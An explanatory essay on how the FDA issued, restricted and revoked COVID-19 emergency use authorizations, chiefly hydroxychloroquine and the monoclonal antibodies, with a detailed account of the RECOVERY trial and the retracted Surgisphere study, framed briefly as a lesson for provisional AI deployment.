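# Revoking and restricting COVID-19 emergency use authorizations, and what this teaches about provisional deployment of AI

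## What an emergency use authorization is and how it ends

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved product in an unapproved way, during a declared emergency. Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US statute on medicines and medical devices, gives the FDA this power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA issued EUAs for vaccines, diagnostic tests, antibody treatments and several older drugs, often on much weaker evidence than it normally requires. It sometimes revoked or narrowed them when the evidence changed. In June 2020 it revoked the EUA for hydroxychloroquine, and from 2021 it withdrew or narrowed the EUAs for antibody treatments that no longer worked against newer variants of the virus.

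Companies release AI systems before anyone fully knows how they will behave, so a provisional release with a stated way to withdraw the system quickly seems like a reasonable compromise. The FDA used this procedure for medical products many times during the pandemic. Its decisions were public and dated, so its record is a good place to see how the compromise works in practice.

Hydroxychloroquine is an antimalarial drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. The same EUA covered chloroquine, a closely related drug. A monoclonal antibody is a laboratory-made protein that binds to one site on the virus and can stop the virus from entering cells. Viruses mutate as they spread, producing variants that each have their own set of mutations. If those mutations change the site where an antibody binds, the antibody may stop working. A randomized trial assigns patients to treatments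 by chance, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the treatment rather than to, for example, doctors choosing healthier patients for the new drug.

### From declaration to authorization

The FDA cannot issue an EUA until the health secretary declares that circumstances justify emergency authorizations. Under section 564, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, the declaration can rest on a domestic threat of attack, a military emergency, a public health emergency that bears on national security or on Americans abroad, or a formally identified "material threat". For COVID-19, the secretary relied on a public health emergency. The FDA (2022) traced its authorization of the anti-inflammatory drug tocilizumab to an action the secretary took on 4 February 2020. According to the Rural Health Information Hub's *HHS* (2026),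 the declaration for drugs and biological products, which include vaccines and antibodies, followed on 27 March 2020. The FDA issued the hydroxychloroquine EUA one day later.

This declaration is separate from the general COVID-19 public health emergency, which was declared under a different statute. The end of that emergency in May 2023 did not end the EUAs.

Once a declaration is in place, the manufacturer usually requests the authorization, as Genentech did for tocilizumab (sold as Actemra). The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an office in the same health department as the FDA, made the request for hydroxychloroquine. The secretary has delegated the power to issue EUAs to the head of the FDA, so in practice the agency decides. It should first consult the directors of the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the department's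 preparedness chief, as far as the emergency allows.

The FDA must then conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening. It must find it "reasonable to believe", based on the totality of the available scientific evidence, that the product "may be effective" against the disease and that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks. It must also conclude that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. Several authorizations for products that worked later ended because this last condition was no longer met.

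### How low the bar is

For full approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works. The same Act defines this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, that qualified experts could use to fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The FDA has traditionally wanted two such trials, or one plus confirming evidence.

The EUA test is weaker than the test for full approval. Approval requires evidence that a product "will have the effect" claimed for it, while an EUA requires only that it "may be effective". The FDA considers well-controlled trials "if available", so it can authorize a product without any. It also weighs potential benefits and risks alongside known ones. Genentech had to acknowledge these limits when it announced its EUA for Actemra. Genentech (2021) wrote that there was limited information about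 the drug's safety or effectiveness in hospitalized COVID-19 patients, and that the authorization was temporary and did not replace formal review.

The gap in speed is just as large. The government office that requested an EUA for hydroxychloroquine received it the same day. When Genentech later sought a wider COVID-19 approval for tocilizumab, it submitted the application on 9 October 2024 and reviewers finished 300 days later, on 5 August 2025, according to the FDA's *NDA/BLA Multi-Disciplinary Review and Evaluation* (2025). The comparison is a little unfair, since this was a standard review of a drug that patients could already get, and it wasn't urgent.

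The low standard for issuing an EUA makes it harder to revoke one. To revoke an EUA because the product no longer meets the effectiveness test, the FDA has to conclude that it is no longer reasonable to believe the product *may* work. A lack of good evidence is not enough, because the product was authorized without good evidence. Someone has to produce fairly convincing evidence that the product doesn't work, or new evidence of harm showing that its benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

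### Conditions, and the duty to keep looking

When the FDA issues an EUA for an unapproved product, it must, as far as practicable, ensure that health professionals and patients know that the product has only emergency authorization, what its significant known and potential benefits and risks are, how much about them is unknown, and what the alternatives are. Patients must also be told that they can refuse the product. The FDA must set conditions for monitoring and reporting adverse events, and manufacturers must keep records that the agency can inspect.

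Other conditions are optional. The FDA may limit who distributes the product, who administers it and which patients receive it. It may also require the collection and analysis of data on safety and effectiveness while the EUA lasts. Under the U.S. Code, use of a product within the scope of its EUA does not count as a clinical investigation, and the FDA does not have to require a trial. A very large number of patients can therefore receive a drug under an EUA without anyone running a controlled comparison.

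The rules are looser still for an approved drug that gets an EUA for a new purpose, as hydroxychloroquine did. Only the duties to inform clinicians and patients are mandatory, and the FDA may not use the EUA to restrict the drug's distribution for its approved uses. US doctors can generally also prescribe an approved drug legally for a purpose the FDA has not approved, which is called off-label use, and this needs no EUA.

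After issuing an EUA, the FDA must review it "periodically" and must regularly review the product's progress toward full approval. Congress set no interval. If an EUA has lasted more than a year, the FDA must explain to the company in writing what stands in the way of approval and what each of them will do about it. An EUA has no expiry date of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities*, it generally stays in effect for as long as the secretary's declaration does, unless the FDA revokes it sooner. For example, the EUA for a test for enterovirus D68, a respiratory virus, lasted from May 2015 until February 2023, when its declaration also ended.

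### Revising, revoking, pausing, terminating

The FDA may revise or revoke an EUA on any of three grounds:

- the emergency circumstances behind the declaration no longer exist;
- the product no longer meets the criteria for issuing an EUA;
- other circumstances make the change appropriate to protect public health or safety.

The statute again uses the word "may", so if a product stops meeting the criteria, the FDA is allowed but not required to act, and it has no deadline. Congress also committed these decisions to agency discretion, which leaves courts little room to second-guess them in either direction. But the FDA must publish its reasons for each authorization and revocation.

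The public health ground is very broad. In September 2021 the FDA used it to add three conditions to a large group of COVID-19 test EUAs with a single letter. The FDA has also used it to revoke EUAs for products that nobody was selling any more.

A revocation ends a single EUA and can take effect immediately. When the FDA (2020) revoked the hydroxychloroquine EUA, the authorization ended on the date of the letter, except that hospitalized patients already taking the drug could continue if their doctors found it necessary. A restriction leaves the EUA in place but narrows where, when or for whom clinicians may use the product, and it can rule out all use. By the time AstraZeneca asked the FDA to revoke the EUA for its antibody combination Evusheld, the product was not authorized for use in any region of the country, because more than 90% of circulating virus belonged to variants it could not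 neutralize. One advantage of keeping the EUA in place was that the FDA could have widened the permitted use again, without issuing a new EUA, if susceptible variants had returned.

News reports often confuse restrictions with revocations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Monoclonal drug wins approval after FDA revoked Eli Lilly's COVID-19 drug* dated the revocation of the antibody bebtelovimab to 30 November 2022, but the FDA restricted the authorization that day. It revoked the authorization on 13 December 2024, after every lot had expired, according to the archive in the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* pages. Using the revocation date to measure how fast the FDA acted would overstate its response time by about two years.

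A distribution pause stops shipments but leaves the legal authorization in place. In June 2021, the FDA and another agency in the health department halted all nationwide distribution of Eli Lilly's antibody pair, bamlanivimab and etesevimab, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. The pair's EUA remained in effect until December 2023. A pause works quickly when the government controls the supply, but it doesn't affect doses that hospitals already have.

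Finally, terminating the declaration ends every EUA that depends on it. The secretary must give enough advance notice of the termination for manufacturers to take back or dispose of unapproved products. The statute sets no matching notice period for revoking an EUA.

### Why authorizations end

Most revocations are not admissions that the product failed. The FDA archive lists 18 ended EUAs for COVID-19 drugs, antibodies, vaccines and related products, counting the joint EUA for hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine once. The FDA's stated reason was that benefits no longer outweighed risks in only two cases: hydroxychloroquine with chloroquine, and bamlanivimab given alone. In nine cases the company had asked for the revocation or no longer wanted to sell the product, typically because stocks had expired or demand had gone. Five of those nine were antibody products that variants had already made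 useless, so the stated reasons don't reflect some real failures. Most of the rest ended wholly or partly because approved products had become available.

Tocilizumab (Actemra) is the clearest example of an EUA being replaced by approval. The FDA issued its EUA in June 2021, approved the drug for hospitalized adults with COVID-19 in December 2022, and extended the approval to children aged two and older on 8 August 2025. The same day, the FDA (2025) revoked the EUA because it considered the approved version of Actemra an adequate, approved and available alternative to the emergency version. The drug itself had not changed, but it no longer qualified for an EUA because it had met the stricter standard for approval.

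The FDA's revocation of the EUAs for the Pfizer-BioNTech, Moderna and Novavax vaccines on 27 August 2025 is harder to classify. In *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products; Availability* (2025), the agency relied on the public health ground. It cited the approved vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for people aged six months to 64 years with at least one condition that raises their risk. It also cited widespread immunity from infection and vaccination, which had reduced severe illness and deaths, and stated that safety concerns were not the basis for the decision.

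That description of the approved vaccines leaves out healthy people under 65. Unlike tocilizumab's approval, the vaccine approvals therefore did not cover everyone the EUAs had covered, which may be why the FDA chose the broader ground over the requirement about alternatives. Vaccination continued under full approval. *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported that the FDA had cleared updated vaccines for much the same groups in August 2026. These revocations were a judgment about who still needed the products, so they show little about how well the FDA reacts when a product stops working.

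The remaining EUAs now have end dates. On 29 June 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency authorizations for COVID-19. The three declarations for medical devices, which separately cover diagnostic tests, respiratory protection such as masks, and other devices, end on 26 December 2026, according to the Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). The declaration for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027. *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), from the law blog Big Molecule Watch, reported that the health department gave the broad availability of approved COVID-19 treatments as its reason and described the delay as time for companies to seek full approval. Neither date appears to have changed as of early December 2026.

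The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorizations for Drugs and Non-Vaccine Biological Products* still listed six COVID-19 products in September 2026, including the antiviral pill Lagevrio, the antiviral Paxlovid (for adolescents only), and the preventive antibody Pemgarda. All six will lose their emergency authorizations on the same day in 2027, regardless of the evidence for each. That date does not apply to a nerve-agent antidote on the same list, because its authorization depends on a separate declaration from 2017.

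Hydroxychloroquine and the antibodies are the informative cases for judging early authorization with fast revocation, because the evidence shifted against them while they were in use. The table gives their dates, with issue and revocation dates taken from the FDA archive. Three restrictions have no exact date. Their entries are based on American Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA Revokes EUAs for Four Monoclonal Antibody Products*, which reported that patients had been unable to receive the products under their EUAs for more than a year before revocation.

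| Product | EUA issued | Earlier pause or restriction | EUA revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine | 28 March 2020 | None | 15 June 2020 |
| Bamlanivimab alone | 9 November 2020 | None listed | 16 April 2021 |
| REGEN-COV (casirivimab and imdevimab) | 21 November 2020 | Restriction, before December 2023 | 13 December 2024 |
| Bamlanivimab with etesevimab | 9 February 2021 | Nationwide distribution pause, 25 June 2021; later restriction | 14 December 2023 |
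| Sotrovimab | 26 May 2021 | Restriction, before December 2023 | 13 December 2024 |
| Evusheld (tixagevimab and cilgavimab) | 8 December 2021 | Restriction, before December 2023 | 13 December 2024 |
| Bebtelovimab | 11 February 2022 | Restriction, 30 November 2022 | 13 December 2024 |

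## Deciding to authorize: hydroxychloroquine in March 2020

The FDA authorized emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine on 28 March 2020 in a letter from its chief scientist, Denise Hinton, to Rick Bright. Bright directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops emergency medical products and had requested the authorization. The authorization covered only drugs from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medicines, and only patients hospitalized with COVID-19 who weighed at least 50 kg and could not feasibly join a clinical trial. It did not cover treatment at home or use to prevent infection.

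According to Drug Topics' *FDA Permits Emergency Use of Experimental Treatments for COVID-19*, the government had accepted donations of 30 million doses of hydroxychloroquine from Sandoz and 1 million doses of chloroquine from Bayer. Doctors could already prescribe hydroxychloroquine off-label, so for that drug the EUA mainly opened up an extra supply. The FDA had not approved Bayer's version of chloroquine for any disease, so the government could not have distributed it without some special permission. But the FDA wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Revocation of the Emergency Use Authorization* (2020) that, as far as it understood, the stockpile had never distributed the chloroquine.

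### The evidence in March

In a June 2020 memo, the FDA listed the evidence it had relied on. Three laboratory papers reported that the drugs acted against the virus in cell culture, at concentrations people could reach on doses considered safe. These results were a good reason to run a trial, but they didn't show that enough of the drug would reach infected cells in a patient's lungs, or that slowing the virus would help someone already sick enough to be in hospital. FDA reviewers later concluded that enough of the drug probably would not reach those cells. Robert Johnson, who ran BARDA's infectious disease division, wrote in an email of 10 March that chloroquine's laboratory effects on other microbes had not "panned out to clinical benefit".

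There was also a brief report on about 100 patients in China. It stated that patients on chloroquine improved, and that they cleared the virus better than a control group did. It did not specify what the control group was, so readers could not tell whether the chloroquine patients had been younger, less sick or earlier in their illness, any of which could have produced the same result.

The French study made the drug famous. Researchers in Marseille compared 20 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, six of whom also took the antibiotic azithromycin, with 16 patients who did not take hydroxychloroquine. On the sixth day, 70% of the treated patients, including all six who took both drugs, had no detectable virus in their swabs, compared with 12.5% of the others.

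Those differences are large, but patients were not randomly assigned to the drug. Some of the controls were patients at other hospitals, and some had refused the treatment. The researchers also left six of the 26 treated patients out of the analysis, three because they had gone to intensive care and one because the patient had died. Excluding patients who get worse can make a drug look very good. The study also measured virus on swabs, so even a flawless version could not have shown that patients recovered faster or survived more often. To connect the swab results to patients' health, the FDA reasoned from other viral illnesses, where a falling viral load may predict that patients will do better.

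On 3 April the society that publishes the journal stated that the article did not meet its expected standard, particularly in how the researchers had explained their choice of patients (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020, *COVID-19 therapeutics*). The FDA could not have known on 28 March that the society would say this, but it could have seen the article's weaknesses itself.

The Congressional Research Service (2020) described the results of small clinical studies from China and France as mixed. A small Chinese trial of hydroxychloroquine, released on 24 March, found no statistically significant benefit. Bright later recalled discussing it that day with Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug center. The FDA left the trial out of its June list, which makes the March evidence look more one-sided than it was, although a trial that small could not have ruled out a benefit.

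The FDA also cited treatment guidelines from several countries, including China and Korea. By the FDA's own description, those countries had based their recommendations on "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data in case series". The guidelines therefore added little independent support, and the FDA was probably counting much of the same evidence twice.

The drugs' safety record was the strongest part of the case for authorization. The FDA had approved chloroquine in 1949 and hydroxychloroquine in 1955, and the doses it suggested for COVID-19 were within the range on the approved labels. Doctors knew the main dangers, including heart rhythm problems and eye damage. But they could learn little from decades of use in malaria and lupus about the risks to very sick patients with a new virus, some of whom were also taking azithromycin, which can disturb the heart rhythm too. The FDA acknowledged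 in its letter that nobody had studied the drugs' safety in COVID-19.

All of this was enough to meet the "may be effective" test. Any cheap, familiar drug with some activity in cell culture and one encouraging small study would probably have passed.

### What else the FDA could have done

Patients would still have taken hydroxychloroquine if the FDA had done nothing. Prescriptions rose by nearly 2,000% in March, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel. The Congressional Research Service reported that off-label prescribing had caused shortages for people who depended on the drug for lupus and arthritis, and that several states had limited what pharmacists could dispense. New York's governor restricted the drug to approved uses and state-approved trials.

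The FDA later cited, as part of the background to its decision, that doctors were already using the drugs widely and that both lupus patients and clinical trials were struggling to get them. Stockpile tablets could ease the shortage if hospitals used them in place of tablets from the ordinary supply. But the EUA did not allow anyone to give stockpile tablets to lupus patients, so any help to them would be indirect, and an official authorization could easily increase demand. A better argument for the EUA was that hospitals receiving the stock had to report serious adverse events, while such reports are voluntary for off-label prescriptions.

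On 25 March, Britain's regulator announced that the drugs could be used for COVID-19 only in trials. Six days earlier, British researchers had launched RECOVERY, a large randomized hospital trial that included hydroxychloroquine. Restricting the drugs to trials was the option most likely to settle whether hydroxychloroquine worked, and the FDA also preferred that patients take it in a trial. But a trials-only rule works best when most hospitals can offer a trial. By 20 April, a US government database listed 123 ongoing trials of the two drugs worldwide, many of which were still recruiting or had not yet started recruiting.

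The FDA tried to provide access while protecting research by limiting the EUA to patients who could not join a trial. The agency did not define when joining was "feasible", so how well the limit protected research depended on how doctors read that word. Several former FDA officials objected at the time that wider access could jeopardize trials. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have less reason to risk getting a placebo.

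Other governments were more permissive than Britain. Singh and Ravinetto write that France let hospital teams use the drug from 23 March, though its public health council advised them to keep it for serious cases. Four days later, Italy allowed it for all COVID-19 patients at public expense. The American decision was somewhere in the middle.

Inside the US government, the main alternative to the EUA seems to have been a looser plan, a nationwide expanded access program for chloroquine. Expanded access is an older FDA route for giving patients an unapproved drug outside a trial. According to Bright, the health department's general counsel, Robert Charrow, told him on 23 March that Alex Azar, the health secretary, wanted such a program. BARDA was to set it up within two days. Patients would record their symptoms in an app from the software company Oracle instead of seeing a physician while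 they took the drug.

Such a program might have reached more people and collected some data on all of them. It would also have sent people at home a drug that can cause fatal heart rhythms. Bright and his colleagues worried about the quality of tablets from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. They discussed a small pilot instead. Woodcock phoned Bright on 24 March and recommended an EUA, because hospital doctors could monitor patients and treat side effects.

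Much of the disagreement about whether the FDA was reckless comes from comparing the EUA with different alternatives. The EUA was lax compared with the British rule. If Bright's account is right, it was also the most cautious option the department's leaders were likely to accept.

### The charge of political pressure

On 19 March, President Trump stood beside the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, and said that hydroxychloroquine "could be a game changer". Two days later he cited the French study on Twitter and demanded that the drug "be put in use IMMEDIATELY". The Select Subcommittee published emails that show how the enthusiasm reached the agency. On 18 March, Azar asked Hahn to make sure that officials were looking at both drugs, after the Fox News host Laura Ingraham had mentioned a manufacturer on her show. On the morning of 28 March, the television doctor Mehmet Oz wrote to Deborah Birx,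 the White House coronavirus coordinator, to praise the French results. Birx forwarded his message to Hahn within the hour, adding "We should talk", and the FDA issued the EUA that night.

These emails show that powerful people were paying attention, but not that they gave an order. Bright went further after the health department removed him as BARDA's director in April 2020. In his first public statement, quoted in a House Energy and Commerce Committee letter about his removal, he said he had resisted funding "potentially dangerous drugs promoted by those with political connections". He then filed a whistleblower complaint with internal emails attached.

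Bright alleged that scientists had advised against moving so soon. On 17 March, Kimberly Armstrong, who led BARDA's work on COVID-19 treatments, told him that scientists at both BARDA and the FDA agreed on waiting for more clinical data. Another BARDA official, Christopher Houchens, warned the same day that just accepting Bayer's donation could encourage widespread use without clinical evidence. Bright described the EUA as a compromise that he and Woodcock had reached to head off the expanded access program. He wrote that he signed the request because his superiors directed him to, and that he edited it to make that clear.

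By his account, the request went to the FDA at 11:31 p.m. on 28 March and the authorization came back at 12:03 a.m., 32 minutes later. The FDA could answer that quickly because its staff had already been working on the question for days. They had also helped BARDA draft the request, so the FDA was judging an application that was partly its own work.

The health department rejected the complaint. In HHS's *CLAIM vs. REALITY* (2020), it called Bright's arguments one-sided and said it had moved him to lead a $1 billion testing program. The FDA did address its letter to Bright and describe the request as his. In August 2021 the department settled with him, according to *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021), published by the Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that handles whistleblower cases. A settlement doesn't establish whose version of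 March 2020 was correct.

The congressional evidence about the authorization is weaker than its reputation suggests. Most of the pressure that the Select Subcommittee documented came after the FDA revoked the EUA, when White House officials tried to get it back. The panel's chairman, Clyburn (2021), published text messages in which Hahn's deputy, Amy Abernethy, warned him about the drugs, but she sent them on 8 and 13 April, so they can't show that Hahn overrode her on 28 March. Armstrong's email is more damaging because of its date, though it contains her summary of FDA scientists' views, not their own words.

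The FDA gave a simpler explanation that did not mention the White House. It wrote that it had evaluated the scientific information available that day and had limited the drugs to hospital patients who could not join a trial. Both accounts could be largely true. Political interest probably explains why the government put so much effort into this drug so quickly. The legal test was so easy to pass that FDA officials could authorize its use without misrepresenting the data.

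The assistant health secretary, Brett Giroir, soon disregarded the limits they had negotiated. On 4 April, according to emails in Bright's complaint, he told officials to "flood" New York and New Jersey with hydroxychloroquine. When the stockpile's deputy director pointed out that the EUA covered only hospital patients, Giroir replied that the EUA "matters not", because the drug was approved and doctors could prescribe it anyway. He also wanted the drug in pharmacies.

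### A stronger case under the same test

The FDA issued its first EUA for a COVID-19 antibody on 9 November 2020, for Eli Lilly's bamlanivimab. This time it had data from a randomized trial, BLAZE-1. Lilly gave 465 non-hospitalized adults with mild or moderate COVID-19 a single infusion of either the antibody or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. Of these patients, 156 received the placebo, 101 received 700 mg of the antibody, 107 received 2,800 mg and 101 received 7,000 mg.

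The results were modest. The trial's main measure was the fall in viral load by day 11, and only the middle dose clearly beat placebo on it, partly because most patients had nearly cleared the virus by then on their own. The FDA put more weight on a secondary outcome, whether patients went to hospital or an emergency room within 28 days. Among those at higher risk of severe illness, 4 of 136 on the antibody went (3%), compared with 7 of 69 on placebo (10%). These were only eleven patients in total, and if three fewer on placebo had gone, the gap would have shrunk to 3% against 6%. The FDA then authorized the lowest dose, which had not beaten placebo on the main measure, because the three doses seemed to have similar effects.

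Even so, the FDA had a fair comparison, an outcome that mattered to patients and a rough estimate of the benefit, and it could fit the EUA to that evidence. It authorized bamlanivimab for people at high risk who were not in hospital and excluded hospital patients, for whom a separate randomized trial had stopped giving the antibody in October because it was unlikely to help them. Bamlanivimab later failed because new variants emerged that it could not neutralize, which no trial in 2020 could have measured. With hydroxychloroquine, by contrast, the FDA did not know whether the drug helped COVID-19 patients at all, and a large randomized trial could answer that within months.

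## Collecting evidence while the drug is in use

One argument for authorizing a drug early is that doing so will help produce the missing evidence. Doctors can report what happens to the patients they treat, and the publicity may persuade researchers to start trials. Cassidy, Dever and colleagues (2020) wrote in *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* that the EUAs for hydroxychloroquine and the antiviral remdesivir "led to follow up assessment via randomized trials". For hydroxychloroquine, the dates don't fit this claim well. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which settled whether the drug helped hospital patients, enrolled its first patient nine days before the FDA issued the EUA. The World Health Organization (WHO) had launched its own large trial, Solidarity, the day before RECOVERY enrolled that patient.

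### What hospitals reported

The EUA came with reporting duties. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Health Care Providers* (2020) required anyone prescribing hydroxychloroquine from the Strategic National Stockpile to report serious adverse events within seven days. Prescribers also had to complete an online survey about how each patient fared. The answers went to BARDA, the office that had requested the EUA.

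According to the FDA, the stockpile had sent about 2.4 million seven-day courses to state and local health authorities by 22 May 2020. By 26 May, BARDA had outcomes for 1,763 patients, or about one patient for every 1,360 courses sent.

Nobody knew how many courses had reached patients, so this figure is not the share of treated patients whose doctors reported back. The federal government did not know how many courses the states had passed on to hospitals, and many may have stayed in storage. If hospitals had given patients only 1% of the courses, the true reporting rate would have been about 7%. The ratio therefore doesn't prove that doctors ignored the rule on a huge scale, but the government had no way to check whether they had. The Congressional Research Service's *Treatment of COVID-19* (2020) noted on 27 May that it was unclear how anyone was tracking or analyzing the data.

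The reports that did arrive were patchy. They omitted the patient's sex in 42% of cases. All but one concerned hydroxychloroquine.

Of the hydroxychloroquine patients in the survey, 68.3% went home and 31.7% died. Most of them survived although doctors had rated 62% as severely or critically ill, but this doesn't show that the drug helped. Nor does the lower death rate among RECOVERY patients on usual care, about 25%, show that the drug did harm. The two groups differed in how sick they were, and American doctors chose both whom to treat and whom to report.

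While the EUA was still in force, the FDA explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions on the Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for Chloroquine Phosphate* (2020) that some patients had improved on the drugs, but that only a group of similar untreated patients could show whether they would have improved anyway. BARDA's survey had no such group, and would still have lacked one if every hospital had complied perfectly and BARDA had received far more outcomes.

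### What adverse-event reports could show

FDA reviewers looked for harm in the agency's database of adverse-event reports, the published literature and calls to poison centers. By 6 May they had found 385 cases in people who took the drugs for COVID-19, 347 involving hydroxychloroquine and 38 involving chloroquine. Serious heart problems occurred in 109 of these people, 25 of whom died. The most common problem was QT prolongation, a delay in the heart's electrical recovery between beats that can lead to dangerous rhythms.

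The reviewers couldn't turn these cases into a rate because they didn't know how many people had taken the drugs. Twenty-five deaths would be alarming among 2,500 users and much less so among 2.5 million. The count of cases was also incomplete, since doctors who prescribed the drugs off-label did not have to report anything. And it was hard to tell what had caused the heart problems, because COVID-19 can itself damage the heart and 84% of the 109 patients were taking at least one other drug that prolongs the QT interval.

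Only five of the 385 cases mentioned use under the EUA. Doctors were supposed to mark such cases with a set phrase in the report, so reviewers could not have recognized cases where the doctor forgot it. Five is still very low, because the fact sheet counted any death during treatment as a reportable event, and by 26 May hospitals had reported more than 500 deaths in BARDA's survey. The two counts are almost three weeks apart, and some patients will have died after finishing the drug, but it looks as though many hospitals completed the survey and never filed the safety report.

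Reports like these are better at revealing that an unexpected harm exists. The reviewers found four cases of methemoglobinemia, a disorder in which the blood carries too little oxygen, which neither drug's label mentioned. Two of those patients died. Reports of heart rhythm problems had already led the FDA to warn on 24 April against taking the drugs for COVID-19 outside a hospital or a trial. A regulator can reasonably issue a warning based on such reports, but it can't determine from them whether a drug saves more patients than it harms.

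### The British trial

RECOVERY's investigators began drafting their protocol on 9 March and enrolled the first patient ten days later. They ran the trial in 176 hospitals and tested several treatments at once. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care alone or to usual care plus one of the treatments. Twice as many patients went to usual care as to any one treatment, because largely the same usual-care patients served as the comparison for several drugs. The investigators kept the work for hospitals to a minimum (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020). Staff filled in one online form when a patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and the investigators took other information from national health records. In this way they enrolled about 15% of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the United Kingdom during the trial.

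The main outcome was death from any cause within 28 days. Doctors and patients knew who was taking hydroxychloroquine, which can bias decisions such as when to send someone home but is much less of a problem when the outcome is death.

The investigators left patients out of the hydroxychloroquine comparison if their doctor thought the drug was clearly necessary or clearly unsafe for them, or if their hospital had none. The rest had a chance of receiving a large dose, 2,000 mg in the first 24 hours and then 800 mg a day for up to nine more days. The EUA suggested 800 mg on the first day and then 400 mg a day, for four to seven days in total. The investigators wanted drug levels in the blood to be as high as was safe, so that nobody could blame a negative result on too little drug. However, a skeptic could argue instead that the dose was too high.

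An independent monitoring committee saw the RECOVERY trial's results as they came in, while the investigators did not. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) describes how the committee decided whether the trial should continue. The committee had no fixed numerical rule for stopping. Under its charter, it had to judge whether the evidence on mortality was strong enough "to affect national and global treatment strategies". By mid-May, about a quarter of the trial's patients were dying, and the investigators calculated that they would need 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care to have a 90% chance of detecting a drug that cut deaths by a fifth, using a stricter than usual test of statistical significance.

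On 13 May the committee reviewed data on 1,387 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine and 2,813 assigned to usual care. The death rate was slightly higher in the hydroxychloroquine group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and a smaller share of that group had left hospital alive. The members were uneasy about this pattern, which statisticians call an "agonising negative trend", but they let the trial continue.

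The committee did not stop the trial because it had not reached its planned size, and they did not think they could reliably estimate the drug's effect yet. They also had to consider how convincing a negative result needed to be, because many people were promoting the drug, including the presidents of the United States and Brazil. If the committee had stopped the trial on a weak trend, the drug's supporters could have fairly replied that the question was still open.

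Because the committee waited, another 174 patients were assigned to hydroxychloroquine between 13 May and the end of enrollment. If the drug raised the death rate by two percentage points, which the trial never established, three or four of them died because of it. They also could not be assigned to RECOVERY's other treatments. One of these, the steroid dexamethasone, turned out to cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. But 89% of the patients who received hydroxychloroquine in the trial had already joined by 13 May, so much of what the committee learned by waiting probably came from their outcomes.

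### A false alarm

Nine days after that meeting, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients from a registry that supposedly covered 671 hospitals worldwide. It reported that hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine did not help, and that patients who took them developed dangerous heart rhythms and died more often. For hydroxychloroquine alone, the reported death rate was about a third higher than among untreated patients (95% confidence interval, 22% to 46%).

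Unlike BARDA's survey, the registry study had a comparison group. But doctors had chosen who got the drugs, and they may have chosen sicker patients. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age. Smaller studies with the same weakness had already produced conflicting results. The Congressional Research Service listed two from the New York area that found no link between hydroxychloroquine and lower mortality, and one from veterans' hospitals that found more deaths among patients taking it. The registry study looked more convincing mainly because it was much larger.

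On the day of publication, Britain's medicines regulator told RECOVERY's investigators about its concerns and wrote that they should immediately stop assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine. It also asked for the trial's confidential mortality results, but the monitoring committee refused to share them. The WHO paused hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity the next day. According to Singh and Ravinetto, France, Italy and Australia stopped enrolling patients in hydroxychloroquine trials, withdrew permission for off-label use, or both.

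RECOVERY's committee could check the registry study's alarming claim against randomized data it already had. *Statement from the Chief Investigators of the Randomised Evaluation of COVid-19 thERapY* (Horby and Landray, 2020), published three days after the committee met on Saturday 23 May, reported that it had found "no cogent reason to suspend recruitment for safety reasons". The effects in the registry study did not match what the committee saw in the trial. The regulator accepted this on Sunday 24 May, and enrollment continued without a break.

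The registry study was then retracted. More than 100 clinicians and scientists had signed an open letter questioning its data, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. The data came from Surgisphere, a company whose founder was one of the study's four authors. The other three arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere would not hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. In Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020), *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, the three wrote that they could no longer vouch for the sources of the data. A *Guardian* investigation found that Surgisphere's employees had little or no background in data or science, according to Axios' *Medical journal retracts study that fueled hydroxychloroquine concerns* (2020).

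This episode counts against the view that regulators should always act on the first sign of danger. The study's practical message, to stop giving patients hydroxychloroquine, was sound. But if RECOVERY's investigators had obeyed the regulator on 22 May, they would have stopped the trial two weeks before it could show whether the drug worked, because of data that nobody outside one small company could verify. The WHO did pause the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, and lost 12 days before resuming it on 4 June.

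### The result

The RECOVERY committee reviewed the data again on 4 June, after another request from the regulator. By then the data effectively ruled out even a modest benefit, so the committee advised the investigators to look at the results themselves. The next day, 69 days after the FDA had issued the EUA, the investigators stopped enrolling patients for hydroxychloroquine and published the main results.

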